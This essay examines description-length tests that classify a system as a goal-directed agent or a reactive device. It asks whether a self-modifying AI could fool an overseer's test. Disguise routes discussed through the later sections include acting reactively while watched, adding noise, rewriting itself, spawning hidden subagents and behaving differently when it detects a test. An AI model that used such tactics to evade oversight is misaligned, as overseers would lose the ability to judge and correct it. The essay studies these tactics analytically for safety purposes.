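# Can a self-modifying system pass as a mere mechanism? Disguise and the description-length tests for agency

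## Agents, devices and systems that rewrite themselves

An agency test takes a record of what a system did and estimates how far the record supports treating the system as an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than as a device, which merely reacts to its inputs. Some of these tests compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. The agent description derives the behaviour from a goal and the world in which the system pursues it, while the device description uses a rule from inputs to outputs and leaves goals out. The test favours the description that accounts for the record more briefly. The overseer who runs the test may use the result to decide what the system is free to do, so a goal-directed system may have a reason to hide its goal. Whether it could do so, especially if it can rewrite its own program, is a largely theoretical question that starts from an idea in the philosophy of mind.

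### Two ways of predicting a system

The two descriptions derive from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could use the laws of nature to trace the machine's physical state forward, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The player could instead follow the program's instructions (the design stance), but Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option, the intentional stance, is to assume that the machine has the goal of winning and certain information about the board, and to work out the most rational move. Dennett regarded adopting this stance as a practical decision that doesn't commit anyone to the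 view that the computer really has desires.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considered the objection that the intentional stance fits everything, even the lectern in front of him. One could say that the lectern is perfectly rational, wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, so it stays put. Dennett replied that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Treating a chess opponent as rational does help with prediction, because it narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. He added that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is an objective fact. If he is right, its predictive success can be measured.

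In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) set aside Dennett's design stance and made "device" the formal counterpart of his physical stance and "agent" that of his intentional stance. They illustrated the difference with three of Dennett's examples.

A falling stone is a device because Newtonian physics explains its motion more simply than a goal does. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground still leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other curve.

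A thermostat is a borderline case between a device and an agent. It can be described by a rule, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting", and neither description is noticeably simpler than the other.

The game-playing program is AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that picks Go moves and plays at a high level even without searching ahead. It is entirely reactive, taking a board position as input and returning a move. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. This is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it.

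The Go network shows that "agent" and "device" imply little about a system's insides. "Agent" here means that a goal gives the better description of the system's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. More importantly for disguise, a system could contain an elaborate plan and still be classed as a device, provided its visible behaviour fits a short rule.

The label "agent" leaves much open, but it matters to an observer mainly because someone who knows a system's goal can predict what it will do when circumstances change. Dennett imagines someone who overhears a woman say on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour, with his boss, and will pick up wine on the way. The listener can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The prediction holds despite traffic, a near collision and a stop at the shop, because the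 husband will adjust to whatever comes up. An overseer would like to know whether a machine will also work around obstacles, including those the overseer put there.

The overseer can't simply look up the machine's objective either, because the system may have ended up with a different objective from the one its designers intended. According to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, no established method reliably attributes goals from outside. They placed a language model in a small grid world and told it to walk to a goal square. In one version the grid also held a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. An observer who had not seen the instructions might well have misjudged the model's goal. Arghal and colleagues point to two deeper difficulties. A system may fail at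 a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so is useful to it.

They conclude that an observer should examine a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. That seems sensible, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Rajcic and Søgaard, argues that behavioural measures depend on what their formalism already assumes about goals and agents, and that internal probes depend on what one takes the internal states to mean. It also argues that both methods struggle to separate one goal from a more finely specified version of it.

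### Probability as code length

Comparing descriptions by length requires a unit, and Grünwald explains the standard choice in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. For every probability distribution there is a code in which the length of each encoded message equals, up to rounding, the negative logarithm of its probability, so more likely messages get shorter codes. Nobody has to build the code, since only the lengths matter. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

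Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the sequence. If the coin is fair, every sequence has probability 1/1024, and so a code length of 10 × ln 2, or 6.93 nats. If the coin is biased and lands heads 80% of the time, a sequence with eight heads has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, and so a code length of 5.00 nats.

| Record of ten tosses | Code length, fair coin | Code length, biased coin |
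|---|---|---|
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 6.93 nats | 5.00 nats |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 6.93 nats | 9.16 nats |

Bayes' rule turns these lengths into degrees of belief. An observer multiplies the prior odds of the two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to the record. Because code lengths are logarithms, that ratio is *e* raised to the difference between the lengths. Eight heads favour the biased coin by 1.93 nats, a factor of 6.9, so an observer who started at even odds should now be 87% confident of the bias. After five heads and five tails, the same observer should be about 10% confident.

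Replace the coins with the agent description and the device description, and this is the outline of the test of Orseau and colleagues. It starts from even odds and uses behaviour alone. If *A* is the code length of the record under the agent description and *D* its length under the device description, then

odds of agent to device = *e*^(*D* − *A*).

The hard part is computing *A* and *D*, since each has to cover a range of possible goals or rules. Because the odds grow exponentially with the lead, a lead of 7 nats already means odds of about 1,100 to 1. Leads also grow as the record gets longer. Eighty heads in a hundred tosses favour the biased coin by 19.3 nats, or more than 200 million to one, although the proportion of heads is the same as before. A system that reveals a little about its goal at every step therefore can't rely on a long record staying ambiguous.

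A system could hide its goal by choosing its actions with fair coin tosses, but it would then stop achieving that goal. Grünwald shows that any code chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening a record of fair tosses by more than 20 bits. A goal would therefore predict the system's actions no better than a rule would, and neither would beat pure chance by much.

The code must be chosen in advance because, once the data are in, anyone can devise a code that represents the observed sequence by the single digit 1. Ascribing beliefs and desires to Dennett's lectern works the same way, since they are chosen after the fact to fit its behavior. The simplest version of the minimum description length principle guards against this by adding the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data encoded with its help. The Go network's full list of weights would predict its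 moves perfectly but still be a poor description by this measure, because the list is so long.

### Policies, utility functions and self-modification

The remaining terms come from the theory of rational agents. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, given everything it has done and observed so far. It may specify one action or give a probability to each. A utility function expresses a goal formally by assigning a number to each course of events. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) assign a number between 0 and 1 to each step and add these up, giving later steps less weight. A rational agent follows a policy that maximizes the expected total.

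Self-modification is an action that changes the policy or utility function governing the system's later actions. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy to use from the next step on. An agent that always chooses its current policy never modifies itself. The definition covers deliberate changes, such as a humanoid robot plugging itself into a terminal to patch its code, as well as accidents, such as a Mars rover running into a rock and damaging its computer.

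Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms that learn from reward, keep running estimates of how much reward each action leads to in each situation, and act on those estimates. As the estimates change, so can the action the program prefers in a given situation. But the procedure for updating and using the estimates stays fixed, and it is already a complete rule for choosing an action given any history, so the program follows one policy throughout. Similarly, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts an agent that edits code as changing itself only if the edit lasts and alters how the agent handles later tasks.

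An outside observer can't always tell whether a system is following a policy or has replaced it. A program might chase a goal for a thousand steps and then overwrite itself with a rule for following walls. Its record could match, step for step, that of a program with one fixed policy of chasing the goal for a thousand steps and following walls for the next thousand. An agency test based only on those two thousand steps can't distinguish the two programs. They may behave quite differently afterwards, because the second program still contains whatever it needs to take up the goal again.

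A system may also rewrite its utility function and so change its policy indirectly. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, permanently setting its utility to the maximum. It then has no further reason to play chess well. In principle, changing the goal can produce any behaviour that changing the policy can, because every ordinary policy is the best one for some utility function. One such function assigns high utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen.

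That construction makes it trivial to say that any system "has a goal", even the stone, whose goal would be to do what stones do. But a description of such a goal has to include the system's whole rule, so it is no shorter than the device description. A test that counts the length of the goal should therefore give the goal description no advantage.

The classic design for a system that replaces its own policy is the Gödel machine, from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, a routine that looks for proofs about the machine's own code. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known of the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it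 finds such a pair, the machine switches, and the new program may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply take the first improvement it finds. It must also ignore even a good rewrite if it cannot prove the benefit.

This design doesn't require the new program to be more sophisticated than the old one. If the utility function rewarded something that an overseer grants only to devices, the machine would rewrite itself into a bare reactive rule as soon as it could prove that doing so would increase its utility.

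AI agents that edit their own code now exist. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe one they built, which raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 60.0% to 85.6% by rewriting the software around a language model, without changing the model itself. Such agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

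### The problem of disguise

Suppose a system pursues a goal, knows how the overseer's test works, prefers the verdict "device", and can rewrite itself. Disguise is any behaviour or self-modification that the system chooses in order to get that verdict from the test. The system might add noise to its actions, follow a simple reactive rule while someone is watching, or permanently replace its old policy with such a rule. Can any of these methods get it the verdict, and how much of its original goal would it have to give up?

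A system that permanently rewrites itself as a thermostat no longer has a goal to hide. "Device" is then the correct classification, even though a goal-directed system arranged for it. An overseer who sees that classification may therefore be looking at a system that never had a goal, one that used to have a goal, or one that still has a goal and is waiting to act on it. The record may be the same in all three cases, so the overseer may be unable to tell which it is.

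## The case for judging agency by the shorter description

For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. He thinks that trying to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that people merely find it handy to treat as if they did would be endless labour. His account rejects the worry that a goal may lie hidden behind a system's behaviour, because that worry assumes the goal is something beyond the behaviour. Anyone who accepts the account has a good reason to judge agency from a record of behaviour, since the record then bears directly on whether the system is an agent.

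### Why a goal might be a fact about behaviour

Dennett's view is stronger than the claim that goals are a convenient fiction, though the two are easy to confuse. He discusses an objection along these lines, in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone, so people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. This might seem to imply that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

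Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. The broker could have placed the same order with indefinitely many other movements, and the market would have carried on in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern that also covers orders the broker might have placed but didn't.

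In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is six frames of 900 dots each, all produced by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white and adds random noise. The noise ranges from very little in one frame to so much in another that the pattern disappears. Listing the dots one at a time transmits any frame in 900 bits. If the noise is light, sending the rule with a list of exceptions takes fewer bits.

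He then applied the idea to a chess-playing machine in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, roughly ten trillion cells can form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, so the machine is certainly a mechanism. But an observer who wants to know its next move can either trace trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps or ask what a good chess player would do. The second method is less reliable, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

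Even a rough prediction can shorten a description considerably. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves in a chess position. If the move played is always among the remaining tenth, and those moves are equally likely, the stance saves ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per move compared with guessing among all the legal moves, which adds up to about 92 nats over forty moves.

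*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends a more cautious view. To critics who accept talk of agency as a useful heuristic but insist that AI systems are really just mechanistic devices, it replies that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency is at least good evidence that the systems really are intentional agents. This is weaker than Dennett's own claim, and the difference is important for disguise. A system could suppress the evidence of its agency and remain an agent, but if agency simply is the pattern in the behaviour, removing the pattern also removes the agency.

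### Averaging over rules and goals

To apply this view, an observer must calculate the code length of a record under "some rule" and under "some goal" without knowing which rule or which goal. Orseau and colleagues solve this by averaging over the possible rules and the possible goals.

At each step *t*, the system receives an input *x*ₜ and returns an output *y*ₜ. Write *x* and *y* for the whole sequences of inputs and outputs. A device *d* is any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next output. Multiplying these probabilities along the record gives *d*(*y* | *x*), the probability of all the outputs given the inputs. The inputs come after the bar because neither description has to predict them. Before looking at the record, the observer gives each rule a weight *w*_d, with the weights adding up to 1. The device mixture is then

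*M*_d(*y* | *x*) = Σ_d *w*_d · *d*(*y* | *x*),

and the device code length is *D* = −ln *M*_d.

Averaging over rules lengthens the code only slightly. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so *D* exceeds the code length under the best rule by at most ln(1/*w*_d), where *w*_d is that rule's weight. If an observer weights a thousand rules equally, not knowing the best one in advance adds at most about 6.9 nats, however long the record gets. In effect, ln(1/*w*_d) is the length of the rule's name, so the test penalises elaborate descriptions provided the observer gives elaborate rules less weight.

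The agent mixture has the same form, with goals in place of rules:

*M*_g(*y* | *x*) = Σ_u *w*_u · π_u(*y* | *x*), with *A* = −ln *M*_g.

Here *u* is a utility function, *w*_u is its weight, and π_u(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the outputs if the system is pursuing *u*. To calculate this probability, the observer also needs a model of the environment, because a goal alone doesn't determine what to do next. The model gives the probability of each new observation after a given history of actions. From the model and the goal, the observer can calculate the value of each available action, which is the utility expected immediately plus the discounted value of acting well from then on.

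Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The procedure here is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. It normally produces a best guess at the reward. Orseau and colleagues instead keep the total probability over all the goals, because they want to know how well goals in general explain the record.

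Real agents make mistakes. If the observer assumed perfect rationality, a single mistake would have probability zero and permanently rule out the goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore assume an "epsilon-greedy" policy, in which the agent picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly if several tie, and one of the other actions with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε either, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1.

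The last step gives the two mixtures equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then yields

P(agent | record) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*A* − *D*)),

which is the earlier formula for the odds, *e*^(*D* − *A*), written as a probability.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats goal and mechanism as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, which needn't compete. (McGregor also worked on the 2018 test.) On that reading, the probability is best understood as a comparison of how well each explanation predicts the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues call it subjective, since it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance.

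That concession weakens a standard criticism. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it only indicates the fit between a formal model and the system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly reads the intentional stance as a view on which one can ask only how well "agent" models a system. A defender of the test can agree with both. Once the observer has fixed the rules, the goals and the weights, the record determines the answer, so anyone who makes the same choices will get the same number. But the observer has to make those choices first, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) objects that the approach presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. It also doubts that one can tell the two apart in this way even in principle.

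### The formulas in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta.

A device's context consists only of its last move and the kind of cell directly ahead of it in that direction: a wall, an empty cell, or a balloon of one of four colours. That makes 24 contexts. A device that always responds to a given context in the same way is just a table with one move per context, and there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such tables. In the table for following walls, the device turns if there is a wall ahead and otherwise keeps going.

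Devices may also be noisy, with any set of probabilities for the four moves in each context. Treating all such sets as equally likely beforehand gives

*M*_d = Π_c [ 3! · Π_i *T*_{c,i}! / (*T*_c + 3)! ].

*T*_c is the number of times the record visits context *c*, and *T*_{c,i} is the number of those visits on which the system made move *i*. The 3 is the number of possible moves minus one. The formula is equivalent to predicting one step at a time, where the next move in context *c* is *i* with probability (*T*_{c,i} + 1)/(*T*_c + 4). On the first visit every move has probability 1/4. If the system keeps responding in the same way, the probability of that response rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, so a habit soon takes few bits to encode.

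On the agent side there are only four goals, one for each balloon, and each has weight 1/4. Reaching the balloon is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The observer has the map, and so can work out the best moves from every square. Averaging over the error rate gives

π_u = Π_best (1/*b*_k) · Π_other (1/(4 − *b*_k)) · 1/[(*T* + 1) · C(*T*, *T*⁺)].

*T* is the number of steps, and *T*⁺ is the number of steps on which the system made a best move. *b*_k is the number of moves that tie for best at step *k*. The first product runs over those *T*⁺ steps and the second over the rest. C(*T*, *T*⁺) is the number of ways to choose *T*⁺ steps out of *T*.

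For a 20-step walk that makes the single best move every time, the formula gives ln 21, or 3.0 nats, and not knowing which balloon is the goal adds at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats. Guessing among four moves at each step would take 27.7 nats. In open space two moves often tie for best, and each tie adds 0.7 nats.

### Four trajectories

The experimenter dictated the triangle's moves. The code lengths below are in nats, and the odds follow from their differences.

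| Record | Device | Agent | Difference | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.47 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 25.46 | 110 billion to 1 for device |

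For the 25 circling steps, the goal description is longer than the 34.66 nats required by pure guessing, because circling takes the triangle away from any balloon about as often as towards it. The device description is much shorter. If the triangle moved in a tight loop, turning at every step, it would visit only four contexts and respond to each in one way. The formula gives 18.08 nats for 25 such steps, close to the reported figure.

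The wall-following figures contain an error. Orseau and colleagues print 17.24 nats as the agent description's disadvantage, but their two code lengths differ by 25.46. At least one of these three numbers must be wrong, and it isn't clear which. Fortunately it hardly matters for the classification, since even 17.24 nats means odds of about 31 million to 1 for "device". (The corresponding figure for circling is off by only 0.07.)

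Orseau and colleagues remark that someone watching this trajectory might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but less so once a simple reactive rule is available. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because avoiding walls isn't one of the four goals. The 45.55 nats only show that the triangle isn't heading for a balloon. A wall-avoiding goal might well do badly too, because in most positions several moves avoid the walls equally well, so the goal wouldn't predict which one comes next. To find out, an observer would have to add that goal to the other four and run the test again.

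The direct walk to the balloon gives the narrowest result of the four. Much of the walk continues in the same direction, which a reactive rule predicts well. The rule fails at the turns because the same context, an empty cell ahead, is followed by a straight move at some points in the grid and a turn at others. The goal and the map together predict the turns.

### Clumsy agents and reactive ones

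The 66-step route is almost twice as long as it needs to be, yet it gives stronger evidence of agency than the direct walk. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, which makes up for the detours.

Each move on a grid takes the triangle one step closer to the balloon or one step further away. If the triangle never wastes a move by bumping into a wall, a 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away must contain 51 good moves and 15 bad ones, an error rate of 23%. Where only one move is best, a good move then takes 0.26 nats to encode and a mistake takes 2.58, for an average of 0.79 per step, compared with 1.39 for guessing. So a goal that is wrong almost a quarter of the time still shortens the description by about 0.6 nats per step, and the total reduction grows over a long route.

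Mediocre performance would therefore not be enough to hide a system's agency. The system would have to perform so badly that its goal no longer helped to predict its behavior, as happened when the triangle moved at random and neither description predicted its movements better than guessing.

The second consequence is that a system can count as an agent without planning. The formula for π_u compares the system's moves with the best moves, regardless of how the system chose its moves. So AlphaGo's policy network can count as an agent even though it is as reactive as a wall-follower. Any rule that reproduces its play has a very long name, and therefore a tiny *w*_d. Shorter rules, such as ones that react only to the nearest few stones, would predict its moves much worse than the goal of winning does.

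A pattern in a system's behaviour can be real even if the system is entirely a mechanism, as with the chess player in the Game of Life. This is a reply to readers who would reject the criterion because a lookup from positions to moves doesn't seem to want anything. Dennett adds that a test of outward behaviour still tells us something about the inside. A simple thermostat does so little that it could be wired to a water tank and regulate the water level instead of the temperature. Engineers could give it eyes to spot shivering occupants, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, its inner workings would suit fewer other jobs. By the same reasoning, a network that plays strong Go in millions of different positions must be organised inside in a way that fits the game, whether or not any part of it represents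 winning.

The AlphaGo verdict, however, rests on argument rather than measurement. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. Calculating *A* for a Go network would require a strong Go player as the observer, to work out the good moves in each position. The goal takes only a few words to state, but deriving predictions from it takes a great deal of computation, which the grid-world formulas leave out of the code length.

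### What this view implies about disguise

Suppose a system knows about the test and always behaves as a device. Someone who holds that agency consists in behaviour can answer that there is nothing left to detect, because a reactive rule predicts everything the system ever does and adding that it "really" has a goal does not improve any prediction.

The program that printed Dennett's six frames alternated black and white in all of them, but the noisiest frame has so much noise that no description based on the stripes is shorter than a list of the dots. Someone who had seen the program might insist that the frame still contains the pattern. Dennett thinks that "indiscernible pattern" sounds like a contradiction in terms and that we should take this seriously. A goal that never shows in anything a system does would also be an indiscernible pattern.

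The grid-world trials include something like a disguise. A person with a purpose dictated the circling moves, and the test still returned "device" at 290 million to 1. A defender would say this is the right answer, because the question was how best to predict the triangle over those 25 steps, and the experimenter's reasons for moving it that way don't improve the prediction.

This should give an overseer some reassurance. Agents are worrying because they work around obstacles. A system that never does so poses no danger of that kind, whatever its history, and if it once had a goal, it passes as a mechanism only because it has given up pursuing that goal.

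All of this depends on the system behaving as a device throughout. McGregor and colleagues define a system's behaviour as what it would do in response to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, and they assume that the theorist knows this or has a model of it. An overseer has only one finite record, which can show that the system has behaved as a device so far, but not that it would do so in every possible situation.

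The tight loop visits four of the 24 contexts. In the other twenty, the device formula still gives every move probability 1/4, so the winning description makes no prediction about what the triangle would do there. One system might circle forever, while another circles until it finds a red balloon directly ahead and then pursues it wherever it goes. As long as no red balloon turns up, the two produce the same record and get the same code lengths. In the contexts that the loop visits, the description predicts that the circling will continue, but only because the list contains no rule such as "circle for 25 steps and then head for the blue balloon".

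One sudden departure from the routine would also leave the classification unchanged, even if that departure were the only act the overseer cared about. After six identical responses in a context, a different response has probability 1/10 and adds 2.3 nats to the device description's code length. That description is ahead by 19.47 nats after the circling record.

Dennett describes a similar situation in which two people, Brown and Jones, interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. Both interpretations predict her behavior well over the long run, but only Brown's implies that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can attribute it to noise, as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct. This may be right about what beliefs are, but it is little help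 to anyone who needs to know beforehand what will happen in the crucial case. Describing a system as having a goal and describing it as following a reactive rule can also lead to different predictions about such a case.

A defender can still reply that Dennett's criterion is reliable prediction, including of future behaviour, so a system that heads for the balloon on its 26th step was never well described as a device. This reply preserves the claim that agency consists in behaviour, but only by counting behaviour the overseer hasn't seen. The observed record is then merely evidence of agency after all, and a system that knows about the test can choose its actions with that evidence in mind.

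## The case that a system aware of the test can pass it

A test for agency draws on only part of what a system does, so a system that knows how the test works can choose its behaviour in that part to influence the result. This argument is about the evidence for agency, so someone who makes it can still accept Dennett's account of what agency is.

### Predictability and luck

Biehl and Polani (2015) made an early version of this argument in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*. They imagine a passive observer with a memory who receives a sequence of sensor readings, and ask which sequences would make the observer suspect that an agent is present.

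An "apparent action" occurs when the observer gets the same reading twice with its memory in the same state, but a different reading follows each time. Nothing the observer knows explains the difference, so it suspects a hidden mechanism. The amount of apparent action in a sequence is the conditional entropy *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *M*), the observer's average uncertainty about the next reading *S*′ given the current reading *S* and memory state *M*. A ball thrown straight up passes each height twice, once rising and once falling, so an observer without memory would see apparent actions. An observer that remembers the ball's previous position can tell rising from falling and sees none.

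"Apparent goal-directedness" is the amount by which a standard program such as gzip can compress the sequence. The idea is that any directedness leaves a pattern, and any pattern makes a sequence more compressible. Biehl and Polani require both apparent action and apparent goal-directedness for agency. A speck of dust jostled by molecules shows much apparent action but hardly any pattern. The ball's path has a pattern but, given enough memory, no apparent action. A thief trying combinations on a safe shows both, because each attempt starts from the same position but continues differently, and the thief never tries a combination twice.

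They conclude that an adversary can fool the observer in only two ways. It can be predictable, so that it doesn't appear to act, or it can rely on luck to achieve its goal, so that its actions show no pattern. Suppose the safe the thief is trying to open has 1,000 combinations. If the thief never repeats a combination, the first hundred attempts take about 5 fewer nats to describe than a hundred random guesses. To hide that pattern, the thief would have to guess at random and allow repeats, which would take about twice as many attempts on average.

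Biehl and Polani also say that an adversary's goal-directedness can stay undetected only if the sequence is completely random. That is true of an ideal compressor, but gzip works mainly by finding repeated strings, so it would miss a pattern of never repeating anything. A real observer will overlook some purposeful behaviour that is far from random.

### Compression by a goal or by a rule

Biehl and Polani treat compressibility itself as a sign of a goal, whereas the test of Orseau and colleagues compares how well two models compress the same record. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes the idea behind that test as the claim that if a system optimises an objective, its behaviour should be highly compressible with respect to that objective. A thrown ball scores high on Biehl and Polani's measure of apparent goal-directedness, but Orseau and colleagues would count it as a device because the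 equations of motion compress its path at least as well as a goal does.

Acting predictably and acting randomly both fool Biehl and Polani's observer, and both also work against this test. A predictable system is classed as a device because a short rule describes it well, as with the circling triangle. A random system is also classed as a device, but only narrowly. In a trial of 100 random moves, the device description took 141.64 nats and the agent description 144.11, which gives a 92% probability of "device". Pure guessing would have taken 138.63 nats, so neither description helped predict the moves. This result doesn't show how much a system loses by adding that much noise.

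Comparing two models also gives a system a way to pass that Biehl and Polani don't discuss. The system can be both orderly and purposeful, provided that the agent model leaves out its kind of order. In another trial, the triangle set off for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. With an agent model that allowed only one goal per record, the agent description took 92.14 nats and the device description 64.49, which would mean odds of about a trillion to one for "device". Orseau and colleagues then used a model in which the goal could change along the way. The agent description shrank to 30.30 nats, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one for "agent".

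The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations. A system that knew the overseer was using the simpler model could have passed just by changing its mind halfway. The overseer would have caught it with the richer model, but only by first thinking of that possibility.

### Hiding an agent whose effects are large

Armstrong (2015), in the blog post *Detecting agents and subagents*, argued that agents are easy to hide because they need not come with recognisable sensors, actuators and a utility function. Someone could hide one in the natural movements of the solar system or in the activity of the internet, and an observer would struggle even to define what to look for. But an agent with large effects is easy to notice. If half the sky suddenly started to change in ways that suited space colonisation, there would probably be an AI somewhere.

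Armstrong proposed identifying the agent by its importance. He considered a slice of space-time around the moment when a superintelligent AI starts running, and defined the agent as the part of that slice that would be most valuable to know about or change. To make this more precise, he imagined an observer that wants only to gather resources. It sees the whole slice but can pass only a limited amount of information to a copy of itself that can act. Almost any other agent would compete with the copy for resources, so the observer would almost certainly mention a powerful rival in its message.

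Armstrong expected an AI restricted by this definition to try to get round it. It might compute a cryptographic hash of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system (a short, scrambled summary that changes if any atom moves) and base its behaviour on the result. Every atom would then matter to the future, and the AI would no longer stand out. He replies that the atoms matter only because the AI is there, so their positions would lose their importance in a counterfactual world without it. The AI might also spread importance across many independent subagents, but the observer could then look for the earlier time when it was all in one place. An AI that will have a large impact can't easily prevent the moment of its creation from being highly informative.

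This is a good defence, but an overseer would have trouble using the definition. To judge how important a system is, the overseer must already know what it will do to the world, which is what a disguised system hides. One commenter objected that Armstrong had really defined powerful things. In a later post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong accepted that his method is better described as detecting influential decisions.

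Armstrong was also more pessimistic in that post about definitions based on behaviour. The best he had found was that agents react and plan. For example, a meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large influence on the future, but any agents present will divert it. He worried that an AI restricted by this definition would simply build subagents that didn't "react" in the way the definition specified. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, he suggested measuring information processing instead. In his example, a robot has to fetch a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors, and someone announces the right door after the robot has started. A robot that uses the announcement always succeeds, while one that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time. He still thought the approach would probably fail without something more.

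A self-modifying system could also pass by creating a subagent, a separate program with the same goal, and then rewriting itself as a device. A test of the original system would correctly return "device" but miss the subagent, which would still have the goal.

### Two systems with the same record

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the general worry as a theorem. The paper is about alignment, meaning whether an AI system has the aims people intended.

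The theorem has three assumptions. The overseer sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The system's policy can depend on a signal *z* that carries some information about whether a test is under way. And there are two hypotheses about the system, θ and θ′, whose policies agree in every history that the test can reach but differ in some others. Writing *E* for the test, the probability of a tested history *h* under θ is

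P_θ(*h*) = ∫ P(*z* | *E*) · Π_i P(*o*_i | *h*_{i−1}) · π_θ(*a*_i | *h*_{i−1}, *o*_i, *z*) d*z*,

where *o*_i and *a*_i are the observation and action at step *i*. The test determines how likely each signal and each observation is, so those factors are the same for both hypotheses. The remaining factor is the policy, and by assumption the two policies agree here. Both hypotheses therefore give every possible record the same probability, and no way of reading the record can do better than guessing between them. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

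The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Even without a signal, the test could not distinguish two policies that differ only in untested situations. The signal matters because it lets a system tell tested situations from untested ones that otherwise look alike. Santos-Grueiro also shows that a weak signal permits only a small difference in behaviour. If tests and real situations are equally common and the signal carries *I* nats of information about which is which, then the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). A signal that is right 57% of the time carries about 0.01 nats, so the probability of any action can rise by at most about 14 percentage points once the test is over. A perfect signal carries 0.69 nats, which is enough that the bound no longer limits the difference.

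A simulation illustrates the theorem. In a 10-by-10 grid, a walker has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Guardrails are always visible in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. A careful policy always takes a safe path around the lava, while a conditional policy does so only if it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful policy failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional policy 0.008%. In deployment, the careful policy failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional policy 48.381%.

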